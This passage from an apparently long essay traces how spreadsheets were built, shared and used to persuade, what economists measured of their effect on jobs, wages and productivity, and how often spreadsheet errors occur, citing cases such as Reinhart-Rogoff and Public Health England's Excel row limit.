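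The comparison also treats the computer as free. Laudon put a complete installation at around $5,000, plus another $5,000 to $20,000 a year for maintenance, training, upkeep and operating time. If one budget model had to pay for the whole first year, the break-even point would rise to between 57 and 134 variants. If ten models shared the cost, it would be between 11 and 18. A personal computer was therefore a poor purchase for somebody with one question and a much better one for somebody who built models all year. (This counts some of the training twice, so the true figures would be a little lower.)

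As with paper budgets, people work out more variants when each one costs less. Some of the spreadsheet's benefit therefore comes from questions that nobody would have sent to a specialist. A firm that compares only the cost of its existing requests will miss this benefit, but it will also miss the hours that managers spend on questions that were not worth asking.

Finally, the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, and a programmer and a manager may well make different numbers of them.

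### Building and checking together

Many people thought of spreadsheets as something a person used alone. Nardi and Miller, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, started from this view too. They were interested in how people who could not program built useful applications. They interviewed 11 users of Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Excel, most of whom were not programmers, and looked at their spreadsheets with them. The interviews filled about 350 pages of transcripts. They found that most spreadsheets in these users' offices were the work of more than one person.

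Betty, the finance chief of an eight-person start-up, built her own models, including the formulas and the layout. When she wanted a complicated formula or a graph, Buzz, a professional programmer at the company, added it to her model. Ray, who ran a finance department in a large corporation, had taken an advanced course in 1-2-3 but did not want to become an expert. He got a programmer in another department to make menus for the spreadsheets his staff used. Louis, a semi-retired engineer in his seventies, avoided the manual and learned from his son.

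People at APEX had also relied on local experts, but the experts there wrote the programs and most users just ran them. Betty wrote most of the program herself and asked for help with small pieces, so she needed less of Buzz's time, and he did not have to understand her whole business first. This is close to von Hippel's idea of dividing a problem according to who has the knowledge, although Nardi and Miller wrote three years before his article.

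Colleagues also shared knowledge of the business. Laura did most of the work on the annual budget and gave it to her boss, Jeremy, on a floppy disk or on paper, pointing out figures that looked odd. He adjusted some of the numbers and added a page that compared the budget with the current year's estimate. Laura then had to study his changes to make sure she understood them. Ray gave his staff templates so that every department would plan its expenses the same way, and later linked their spreadsheets.

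They also checked one another's work. Ray looked for figures outside a reasonable range, compared the sum of the row totals with the sum of the column totals, tried some of the calculations on a calculator, and went through formulas with pencil and paper. He thought most of his staff's errors were in the formulas, and said that in a big model it was hard to follow references "pointing all kinds of different directions". Nardi and Miller argue that a second person can easily see an error that its author is too familiar with to notice.

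Laudon's survey is less reassuring. Checking data, checking programs and formulas, and reviewing documentation were the least common of the management practices he asked about. The two findings are compatible, because Laudon asked whether a particular person or unit had the task, while Ray checked his staff's spreadsheets on his own initiative. But this means the quality of checking depended heavily on having a boss like Ray. Nardi and Miller also recruited their 11 users through informal referrals and relied mostly on the users' descriptions of their own habits, so careless users and people who worked alone may be underrepresented.

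### Who received the results

Sharing the work does not show whom the result was for, since Betty could have built a spreadsheet with Buzz's help and then used it only for her own decisions. In Rockart and Flannery's full study, from before personal computers were common, about a third of the applications were for personal use and more than half served a single department.

Casey and Kveene, two Air Force officers writing a master's thesis, asked computer users directly who most often used the results of their computing. They received 258 replies from Air Force bases and 158 from civilian organisations around Dayton, Ohio:

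| Main user of the results | Air Force | Civilian, no information centre | Civilian, with information centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who did the computing | 15% | 27% | 20% |
| That person's boss | 7% | 14% | 29% |
| That person's unit | 44% | 25% | 12% |
| Other units | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| No one, or don't know | 4% | 2% | 0% |

In all three groups, more than 70% named somebody else. The samples were not random, and the question covered all computer work, including word processing, so the share for spreadsheets alone could be quite different. Respondents could also give only one answer, even if they used a result themselves before passing it on. But given these figures, it is hard to argue that office computing in general was something people did for themselves.

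Two of the people Nardi and Miller interviewed made spreadsheets for others to use. Laura said she usually thought of hers "as being used by somebody else", and she once faxed a hundred pages to England overnight so that executives could read them before a meeting. Jennifer, an accountant at a telecommunications company, condensed 43 pages of spending figures from the mainframe into one page for the board of directors. When the finance chief asked for projections for the next two quarters, she changed the page accordingly, and he showed it to the board to get the next quarter's budget approved.

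At these meetings people almost always looked at paper copies or slides. Nardi and Miller found no extended example of a group using a live spreadsheet together, though they could imagine people trying what-if calculations on a projector. So the people who made the decision read a fixed copy of a spreadsheet that its builder could still change. Jennifer could add a column or change a forecast, but a board member holding a printout could only ask her boss about it.

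### Calculating in order to persuade

Some people did the calculation after they had made up their minds. Laudon cites a 1985 survey which found that San Francisco Bay Area executives used personal computers more to communicate decisions they had already made, or to convince others of them, than to analyse the options beforehand. In another survey he cites, a third of 100 corporate executives used them in making critical decisions, up from 8% two years earlier. These are weak sources, and Laudon warns that many trade-press surveys were disguised marketing. Still, they fit Frankston's remark about selling ideas and avoiding blame.

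In his 1984 essay, first published in *Harper's*, Levy had already described how people used spreadsheets to win over bosses and investors. He called the spreadsheet both a tool and a world view, "reality by the numbers". He worried that people would forget that the businesses they built on their screens were imaginary, and would neglect whatever they found hard to express as a number.

The three-year forecast from the previous section shows how the same steps can serve analysis or persuasion. With sales growing by 10% a year, profit in the third year is 23,400. Suppose the owner thinks an investor will want to see at least 30,000. The owner can type higher growth rates into cell B1 until the profit is high enough. At 18%, it reaches 30,696. Someone who wanted to know how much growth the business needed to reach 30,000 would do the same thing. The difference is whether the owner tells the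 investor that sales would have to grow by 18% a year to reach that profit or that they will grow that fast. The investor can't tell from the printout how the owner arrived at the figure.

From the start, many people built spreadsheets for bosses, boards and investors. So even if a large share of LLM output is made for other people, that alone would not make LLMs different from spreadsheets.

The contrast between working for oneself and working for others applies better to how the work was done than to what it produced. Laura had to look at the monthly figures before anybody else did and decide whether they made sense. When the company's president asked what she had assumed, she could usually explain, because she had put the assumption in herself. Nardi and Miller think this is why the arrangement worked as well as it did, even though the printouts did not show all the assumptions. An executive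 could telephone the person who had built the model and get an answer without involving a programmer.

That advantage depended on the builder being available. At APEX, one employee had written a model that turned the company's sales plan into regional targets. Regional analysts wrote their own programs to use its results, which eventually helped determine salesmen's bonuses. By then, most of the people who depended on the numbers had never seen the formulas. The employee maintained the model but had not documented it, and perhaps nobody else could have explained it. The model ran on the time-sharing system, but a spreadsheet can spread through a company in the same way.

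## What economists could measure of the effect on jobs, wages and productivity, 1984 to 2018

Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant, thought a spreadsheet program had cut a twenty-hour job to fifteen minutes. If millions of people had saved even a small part of that time, the savings might have shown up in national figures for jobs, pay or output. Economists looked for such effects from the late 1980s on. Their main difficulty was that most of the data recorded only whether someone used a computer, not what they did with it.

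### How many people used spreadsheets

The best counts of computer use at work come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey of about 60,000 households from which the US government calculates the unemployment rate. The Census Bureau added questions about computers in October 1984 and repeated them in 1989, 1993 and 1997. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimates that 24.6% of workers used a computer on the job in 1984 and 37.4% in 1989, including people at mainframe terminals.

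Published figures on spreadsheet use are also available from 1993. The National Center for Education Statistics tabulated the 1993 survey answers in *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (1997) and the 1997 answers in a later table of the same name. The Census Bureau's *Purpose of Computer Use at Work by People 18 Years and Over* (1999) gives a finer breakdown of the 1997 answers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) covers a later survey. The last column here is the share who used spreadsheets multiplied by the number of people who used a computer at work.

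| Survey | Computer users at work | Category | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 51.1 million | Analysis or spreadsheets | 36.1% | 18.4 million |
| October 1997 | 63.9 million | Analysis or spreadsheets | 40.9% | 26.1 million |
| October 1997 | 63.9 million | Spreadsheets | 32.4% | 20.7 million |
| October 2003 | 77.0 million | Spreadsheets or databases | 64.2% | 49.4 million |

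The only figure for spreadsheets alone is from 1997, when 20.7 million people, about 16% of all workers, used them. The share of computer users who used spreadsheets appears to double from 32.4% in 1997 to 64.2% in 2003, largely because the 2003 question combined spreadsheets with databases. In 1997, 34.1% of computer users used databases and some used both, so the share using at least one was between 34.1% and 66.5%. The 2003 figure falls within that range, so the share may not have risen at all.

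Spreadsheets were most common among managers and professionals. In 1997, 42.8% of computer users in those jobs used one, compared with 27.9% in technical, sales and administrative jobs and 9.6% in service jobs. The share was 34.7% in farming, forestry and fishing, but only 311,000 people in those jobs used a computer.

These figures don't show how many people built models. Anyone who typed numbers into a colleague's template counted the same as someone who wrote formulas all week. Dan Bricklin's mother, a school principal, used a spreadsheet to track students. He told Goldstein that it took her a couple of years to discover it could calculate.

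In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million end-user programmers by 2005. In *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) found that his method had estimated the number of computer users in businesses, whether they programmed or not. They projected that 90 million people would use computers at work in 2012. More than 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases, and more than 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. The official projection for professional programmers was under 3 million.

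The 2003 survey has a similar gap. Bob Frankston had predicted that VisiCalc would make everybody a programmer, but about 12.6 million people said they programmed at work, so at least 36.8 million used spreadsheets or databases without saying they did. Some of them presumably wrote formulas and didn't think of it as programming, while others only entered data, but the survey data don't distinguish the two groups.

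### Clerks and accountants

The best-known claim about jobs is that spreadsheets replaced bookkeepers but made more work for accountants. According to Goldstein, clients began asking accountants to work out what would happen if they hired more people, cut a price or borrowed money, because the answers had become easy to get. He gave no numbers in that broadcast. The BBC quotes his programme, *Planet Money*, as finding 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants. Greg Ip made much the same argument in a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* column, "We Survived Spreadsheets, and We'll Survive AI".

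These numbers are hard to check against official statistics because the government changed its list of occupations several times. The Current Population Survey got new occupation codes in 1983 and again in January 2003, so some people may have changed category without any change in their work. Employers can also start calling a bookkeeper an accountant.

An official series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counts bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks who are employed full time. Their number fell about 10%, from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 1,004,000 in 2004. This fits the popular story that spreadsheets eliminated 400,000 jobs, but the series can't confirm the figure or the cause, because it starts 21 years after VisiCalc and leaves out part-time and self-employed bookkeepers.

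The number of accountants may have done little more than keep up with the workforce. Total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, from roughly 99 million to 149 million. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, which puts the earlier total at about 1.94 million. If that was 600,000 more than in 1980, the profession had grown by about 45%, from about 1.3 million. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from different years. If it is about right, the fall in clerks would be the more interesting change, since an occupation that kept its share of jobs would have grown by half.

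Even so, spreadsheets may not have been the main cause. Accounting packages record each transaction in the right accounts and add up the totals, which is closer to a bookkeeper's daily work than what-if calculations are. In 1993, according to NCES, 50.6% of computer users in administrative and clerical jobs used computers for bookkeeping, invoicing or inventory, and only 27.9% used them for analysis or spreadsheets. Among executives and managers the two shares were almost equal, at 54.3% and 54.5%. The categories overlap, because people can keep books in a spreadsheet. Still, accounting packages probably did more to replace clerks, and spreadsheets more to change the work of managers.

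Demand for accountants also depends on tax rules and on auditing requirements, which Congress tightened in 2002. Faster calculation doesn't always lead to more accounting jobs. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that time-saving software may have contributed to the recent shortage of accountants.

### Did computer users earn more?

If spreadsheets and other programs made people more productive, employers might have paid more to those who could use them. Alan Krueger, a labour economist at Princeton, tested this for computers in general, in a paper he published in final form in 1993. He used the CPS surveys of October 1984 and October 1989, with more than 13,000 workers in each year, and estimated the equation

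ln *W* = *Xb* + *aC* + *e*

*W* is a worker's hourly wage. *C* is 1 if the worker uses a computer on the job and 0 otherwise. *X* is the characteristics Krueger controlled for, such as education and experience, and *e* is everything he could not observe. With no controls, *a* was 0.2765 in 1984, which means computer users earned 31.8% more than non-users, since exp(0.2765) is 1.318.

Computer users were also better educated and worked in better-paid occupations, so the premium shrank as he added controls:

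| What Krueger held constant | 1984 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and other personal characteristics | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupational groups | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same, but with 44 narrower occupational groups | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

It isn't obvious which row is right. Someone might get into a better-paid occupation because they can use a computer, and controlling for occupation would then hide part of the benefit. But the premium fell by more than two-thirds as Krueger compared people who were more alike, and it might have fallen further if he could have observed everything that employers do.

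Krueger worried about this too and tested for it in several ways. If computer users earned more only because they were more able, people who used a computer only at home should also have earned much more. In 1989 their premium was about 7%, compared with about 18% for people who used one only at work. In another survey, the premium among workers with exactly a high-school education stayed at about 11% after he accounted for school grades and test scores. He also telephoned temporary employment agencies, 83 of which answered at least some of his questions. They put the typical pay of a secretary with computer skills at $12.77 an hour, and of an otherwise identical secretary without them at $9.14. That is a premium of 40%, compared with his own estimate of about 9% for secretaries in 1989.

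Krueger's evidence about particular uses of computers is much weaker. Electronic mail was the best-paid use, and he thought this was probably because senior executives used it. Bookkeeping paid slightly less than the average task. He also estimated that bookkeepers who used a computer earned about 9% more than those who did not (0.089 in log terms), but the standard error was 0.062, so the data could not rule out a premium of zero.

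DiNardo and Pischke's *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1996, published in a journal in 1997) applied Krueger's method to German surveys that also asked about other tools. The wage premium for using computers was very similar to the American one. But people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work also had large premiums, as did those who worked sitting down.

Employers are unlikely to pay extra for the ability to use a pencil, since almost every worker has it. The pencil premium must come mostly from the kinds of people who use pencils at work and the jobs they do, and the same could be true of computers. Computers may still have affected pay, but Krueger's method would produce a premium either way, which is a serious problem for his estimate.

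*Returns to pencil use revisited* defends the idea that computers were different from pencils. In West Germany in the late 1990s, occupations that took up computers shifted towards analytical work and dealing with people, and away from routine tasks. The spread of pencils had no such effect. This is good evidence that computers changed what people did at work, but it doesn't show that using a computer caused the 10 to 15% wage premium Krueger found.

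An experiment can avoid the problem of abler people being more likely to get computers. Fairlie and Bahr studied one that gave free home computers to randomly chosen students at a community college. They found no effect on the students' later earnings, and argue that selection may bias studies without random assignment. Their result doesn't settle the question for the 1980s, because most of the students could presumably already use a computer elsewhere, and the experiment tested the effect of having a computer at home rather than a job that requires one.

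Krueger also thought computers could explain part of the growing pay gap between more and less educated workers. An extra year of education went with about 7.6% higher wages in 1984 and 8.6% in 1989. When he held computer use constant, the increase was 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.0, so computers accounted for about 40% of it. But *Computers and the Wage Structure* objects that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 happened in the early 1980s, and Krueger himself cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of business establishments had a personal computer in 1984. Spreadsheets on personal computers therefore probably came too late to cause most of that growth, whatever effect mainframes had.

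### Routine tasks

The wage studies treated computer use as a single activity. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) instead asked which tasks a computer can do. They concluded that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more useful in tasks that involve complex communication or solving new problems.

A budget has both kinds of task. Recalculating twelve months of materials costs after a change in sales only requires following rules, and VisiCalc automated it completely. But Laura, the accountant, relied on her knowledge of the trade show, not on a rule, to recognise that one odd month in her budget was correct. Faster recalculation made her judgement more valuable, because she could apply it to more versions of the budget. It also reduced the need for someone like Jackson's employee, who had checked every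 figure.

Autor, Levy and Murnane combined descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with data on who worked in it from 1960 to 1998. Where computer use grew more, routine work shrank and non-routine mental work grew, even among people in the same industry or with the same level of education. They calculated that these shifts could explain 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that 60% came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

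This last finding is another reason to be cautious about the counts of clerks and accountants. An accountant in 1998 might have spent the day on quite different work from an accountant in 1980, and a count of job titles would not show the difference.

By comparing industries, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) had estimated in *Computing Inequality* that computers might explain 30 to 50% of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, a lower but compatible figure. Both papers cover computers of every kind, including the mainframes that ran payrolls and the machines that controlled factory equipment, so neither can isolate the effect of spreadsheets.

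### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year in the quarter century after the Second World War. From 1973 to 1995 it grew by only about 1.5% a year, even though companies were buying more and more computers. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

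It was still early to expect much from personal computers, because little more than a third of establishments had one even in 1989, according to the survey that Krueger cites. A rough calculation also suggests that the spreadsheet's effect would have been hard to see in national figures, however useful it was.

Suppose the 20.7 million spreadsheet users in 1997, who were 16% of workers, each saved two hours of a forty-hour week. The two hours is an invented figure. Each user would save 5% of their time, which comes to 0.8% of all working time. Spread over the 18 years since VisiCalc went on sale, that would add less than 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even a saving of a whole day each week would add less than 0.2 points a year. Solow's remark is therefore weak evidence that spreadsheets failed to raise productivity.

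The effect on output could be larger or smaller than the time saved would suggest. Better decisions could be worth far more than the hours spent on the calculations. But some users spent the time they saved on extra scenarios that changed nothing. Others used spreadsheets to win budget arguments or attract investors, which may have helped them mainly at the expense of colleagues or rival firms.

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered a more general explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity also began to grow faster.

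A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They had to redesign the factory to get these benefits, and few would tear down a good building to do it.

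David was writing about computers in general, but his comparison fits some uses of the spreadsheet. A company that used 1-2-3 to prepare the same annual budget and gave its directors the same printout was like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts.

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied this kind of redesign in "Technical Progress and Co-Invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers" (1996). Co-invention is their term for the changes in work and organisation that users must devise before they can benefit from a new technology. They looked at large computing sites that could move from mainframes to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share work with central machines over a network. The hardware was available to everyone, but sites with complicated custom programs were slow to switch because they had the most to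 reinvent. Some of these sites would also have benefited most from better computing.

Spreadsheets needed unusually little co-invention at first. Accountants already worked in rows and columns and knew what questions they wanted to answer. At the hypothetical prices in the earlier cost comparison, an accountant could recover the cost of learning to use a spreadsheet after about six variants of a budget. This helps to explain why individuals adopted spreadsheets so readily. Changes that involved more people, such as the templates and checks that the finance manager Ray set up for his staff, took longer to devise.

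The strongest evidence that such changes paid off comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's "Computing Productivity" (2003), which covers 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared growth in each firm's stock of computers with growth in its output, after allowing for its other capital and its labour. Computers contributed about as much to output as they cost when growth was measured over one year, and up to five times as much when it was measured over five to seven years.

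If computers account for 1% of a firm's costs, a 10% increase in its stock of computers would raise output by 0.1% at a normal rate of return. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's largest long-run estimates imply an increase of about 0.5%. They think the difference reflects new ways of working and other investments, which firms paid for alongside the computers but which standard accounts leave out.

There are other possible explanations. Well-managed firms may both buy more computers and grow faster, and errors in measuring computers tend to lower the one-year estimates more than the long-run ones. But the pattern fits the idea that co-invention took several years. National productivity growth also recovered after 1995, but by then computers were far more powerful and firms were connecting to the internet, so the recovery is very weak evidence about the effects of a program from 1979.

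### Studies that come closer to the spreadsheet

In "New Technologies and the Labor Market" (2018), Enghin Atalay and colleagues distinguished one kind of software from another by searching job advertisements published in the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 1960 to 2000. The advertisements named 48 technologies, from programming languages to office software, and described what the new employee would do. Most new technologies were associated with more analytical work and less routine work. In the model they built from these data, such technologies moved workers out of routine tasks and raised the pay of college graduates relative to that of other workers.

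Microsoft Office was a notable exception and had the opposite effects. Because Office includes Excel, this could count against the view that spreadsheets mainly helped people do more analysis. But the result shouldn't be read as a finding about spreadsheets, because Office also includes Word, and many of the job advertisements that asked for Office may have been for secretaries and clerks. Employers could also leave Excel out of an advertisement for a financial analyst because they took it for granted.

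Scaffidi (2017), in *Workers who use spreadsheets and who program earn more than similar workers*, estimates that people who did both earned roughly 10% more than people who did neither. This estimate is more relevant to spreadsheets than Krueger's premium, but it doesn't separate spreadsheets from programming, and the 2003 CPS data combine spreadsheets with databases. As with the wage premium for pencil use, the gap may also reflect skills that workers already had, since an employer who asks someone to build a budget model has probably already decided that this person is good with numbers.

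No published study appears to have isolated the spreadsheet's causal effect on jobs, wages or productivity. Economists' data on spreadsheets mostly show how many people used them and in which occupations. The larger findings, on pay, routine tasks and firms' output, are about computers in general.

The early 1980s might still allow a better test. For roughly its first year, VisiCalc ran on few machines besides the Apple II, and 1-2-3 at first ran only on the IBM PC and close copies of it. In principle, someone could compare similar offices that owned different computers and see whether those that could run a good spreadsheet changed their staff or their budgeting sooner. That would require purchase records from the time and offices that had picked their computer for reasons other than the spreadsheet, but many had bought an Apple II because it ran VisiCalc.

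## Spreadsheet errors and attempts to control them, 1987 to 2020

The earlier cost comparison between a specialist and a spreadsheet did not account for errors. In 1987, Brown and Gould published an experiment in which nine experienced users each built three spreadsheets from written descriptions. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combined this result with those of similar experiments, which had about a thousand participants in all. Overall, 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

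### Why the mistakes stay hidden

In the three-year forecast used earlier to show how VisiCalc worked, second-year sales were B3*(1+B1), where B1 held the growth rate. If the manager copies this formula to the third year and forgets to keep B1 fixed, the copy reads C3*(1+C1). C1 is empty and the program treats an empty cell as zero, so third-year sales stay at 110,000 and profit comes out at 19,000 instead of 23,400. The program shows no warning, and two years with the same profit look believable.

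Now suppose the formulas are correct, but a colleague types 121000 into the cell for third-year sales without noticing that it holds a formula. The number matches the formula's result, so no other figure changes. A month later somebody raises growth to 12%, and third-year profit stays at 23,400 when it should rise to 25,176. Panko calls this hardwiring and cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found it in about 30% of spreadsheets. It can happen because a spreadsheet keeps the program and the data in the same grid. The accountants of the 1970s could not change their programs, so they could not break them by accident.

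In one experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of the errors were mistakes of logic, 23% were slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions. Omissions are harder to see because there is no wrong cell to find. For example, if a forecast leaves out the cost of insuring a new building, it will look complete to a reader who has also forgotten the insurance.

People are poor judges of their own work, too. In another experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. When the researchers asked the class who thought they were among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

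### Counting the errors

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averages 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone, and finds errors in 3.9% of cells. Professional programmers do only a little better, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections. But software companies remove roughly 90% of the errors in a program before delivering it, and testing takes about a third of their effort. So a manager who builds a budget model may make about as many mistakes as a programmer would, but skip the testing that catches most of them.

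Panko combines 85 intensive audits of workbooks in actual use, which found errors in 94% of the workbooks. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, question an earlier version of this calculation, which found errors in 94% of 88 workbooks and in 5.2% of cells. Three of its seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little or no definition of an error.

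One source supplied 30 of the 43 workbooks behind the 5.2% average cell error rate. Its auditors had raised an "issue" about 6.9% of the formulas in first drafts, and the builders then revised those drafts six times on average. Leaving this source out reduces the average cell error rate to about 1.3%, but hardly changes the share of workbooks with at least one error, which is about 91% of the remaining 58. The claim that most large workbooks contain an error is therefore much better supported than any particular cell error rate.

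Even that claim depends on which workbooks people choose to audit. Pryor points out that they may pick the ones they trust least, which would overstate the problem, or important ones built with special care. The claim also depends on what counts as an error. British tax inspectors who counted only mistakes that led to extra tax found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets.

The three critics also did their own audits. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), 25 people in five organisations each supplied a workbook, and the auditors discussed every suspicious formula with its builder. Of 381 suspicious items, 117 were errors. Of these, 47 had no effect on the results, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Most of the others changed a figure by less than 10%, but the largest changed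 one by more than $110 million.

The builders were often untroubled. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but saw that it gave the right answer. The auditors saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. A staff rota for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while workbooks that calculated tax liabilities of billions of dollars were complex and error-prone.

These results may be too favourable, since the volunteers chose workbooks they understood well. In an earlier study of 50 workbooks, the same team had found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. Panko objects that the team spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook, compared with about a week in the intensive audits. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the team had no access to the workbooks' builders, so it let some suspicious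 formulas pass.

There is even less evidence on how many workbooks are badly wrong. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two professional spreadsheet auditors independently suggested that about 5% contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. Both were experienced, but the figure is only their impression.

### From a wrong formula to a wrong result

Even a low error rate can be a problem because results depend on many formulas. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) explains that if a share *p* of formulas is wrong and a result depends on *n* of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 2% of formulas are wrong and a result depends on 50, that chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

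| Share of formulas wrong | 10 formulas | 50 formulas | 200 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 86% | over 99% |

The calculation assumes that formulas go wrong independently, which is doubtful. When someone copies a wrong formula across a row, every copy is wrong. In the 50 audits, one mistake affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains that Panko and Halverson count such a mistake once, in the cell where it arose. An auditor who counts every affected cell could report a rate ten times as high for the same workbook.

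Errors also cluster in certain workbooks. Powell and colleagues audited 25 workbooks and found 117 errors, an average of 4.7 each. Nine workbooks had no errors, including all five from one small consulting firm, while two had 66 between them. If the errors had fallen at random on workbooks of similar size, each workbook would have had less than a 1% chance of being clean. Differences in size probably explain some of the clustering, but differences in skill and care must matter too.

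Fewer results are affected when errors are clustered. In an extreme case, where one person in ten gets 20% of their formulas wrong and everybody else makes no mistakes, the average is still 2%, but only about 10% of results that depend on 50 formulas contain an error. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high even if the true error rate is 2%, and some of the errors it includes would not change the answer. On the other hand, audits can't detect that somebody has modelled the wrong problem.

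### Three failures

In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that between 1946 and 2009, advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% in years when their public debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut deficits, including Paul Ryan in the United States and George Osborne in Britain, cited their work. But the formula for the average covered rows 30 to 44 of a list that ran to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

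Herndon, Ash and Pollin found the mistake after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Their paper, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), puts the correct figure at 2.2%. The wrong range alone would have reduced this only to 1.9%. Most of the gap came from decisions that would have had the same effect in any program. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some post-war years for three countries and given every country equal weight, so New Zealand's one very bad year, 1951, counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff later acknowledged the spreadsheet error but stood by their weighting. The range error's 0.3 percentage points seem unlikely to have changed any government's budget.

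JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives held by its chief investment office. A new model calculated the office's Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a bad period. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the bank's finding that a formula error in a spreadsheet had lowered this estimate.

A US Senate subcommittee called the model "untested, unautomated, error prone" and noted that it depended on daily manual uploads of trading data, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *A 3,000 Word, 48-Point Analysis Of The Whale Trade Investigation*. Its developer worked for the traders rather than the risk managers and had never built such a model.

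The error made the position look safer, but the traders had chosen it. According to the magazine CFO, the office's risk committee met infrequently, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blamed the office's poor judgment, execution and escalation. A correct figure might have led somebody to step in sooner, but there is no good way to estimate how much of the $6 billion that would have saved.

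The third case involved a row limit rather than a wrong formula. In the autumn of 2020, Public Health England used Excel to process positive Covid tests, and cases beyond the maximum number of rows in a sheet were cut off. Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, report that 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, or 15 to 20% of the total, did not go to contact tracers immediately.

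By chance, the error affected some areas more than others, so Fetzer and Graeber could compare them. Their *Non-Technical Summary* gives a conservative estimate of more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 deaths. If that is right, this was by far the most harmful of the three errors. The delay is certain, but the estimate of its effects depends on the areas being otherwise comparable and on contact tracing being very effective. In *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 97 studies and rated the evidence for most measures, including contact tracing, as very uncertain or inconclusive.

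### What firms did about it

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave American companies a legal reason to worry about spreadsheets by requiring managers to assess the controls on their financial reporting. The natural first step was an inventory that listed each important spreadsheet, its owner and what depended on it. These lists could be very long. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. Auditing them all would take about 1,300 years of work at one person-week each, or more than 100 years at 3.25 hours each.

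Firms therefore had to decide which spreadsheets to check. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) describes a program that helps auditors do this.

Having a second person review a spreadsheet still leaves many errors unfound. In an experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83%. In another test, software that scans for suspicious cells caught only 27% of planted errors. Powell and colleagues describe a third experiment, in which people who could see the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the numbers. Finding out whether a spreadsheet's result is right therefore takes a lot of time and skill, and the same concern applies to workbooks made by LLMs.

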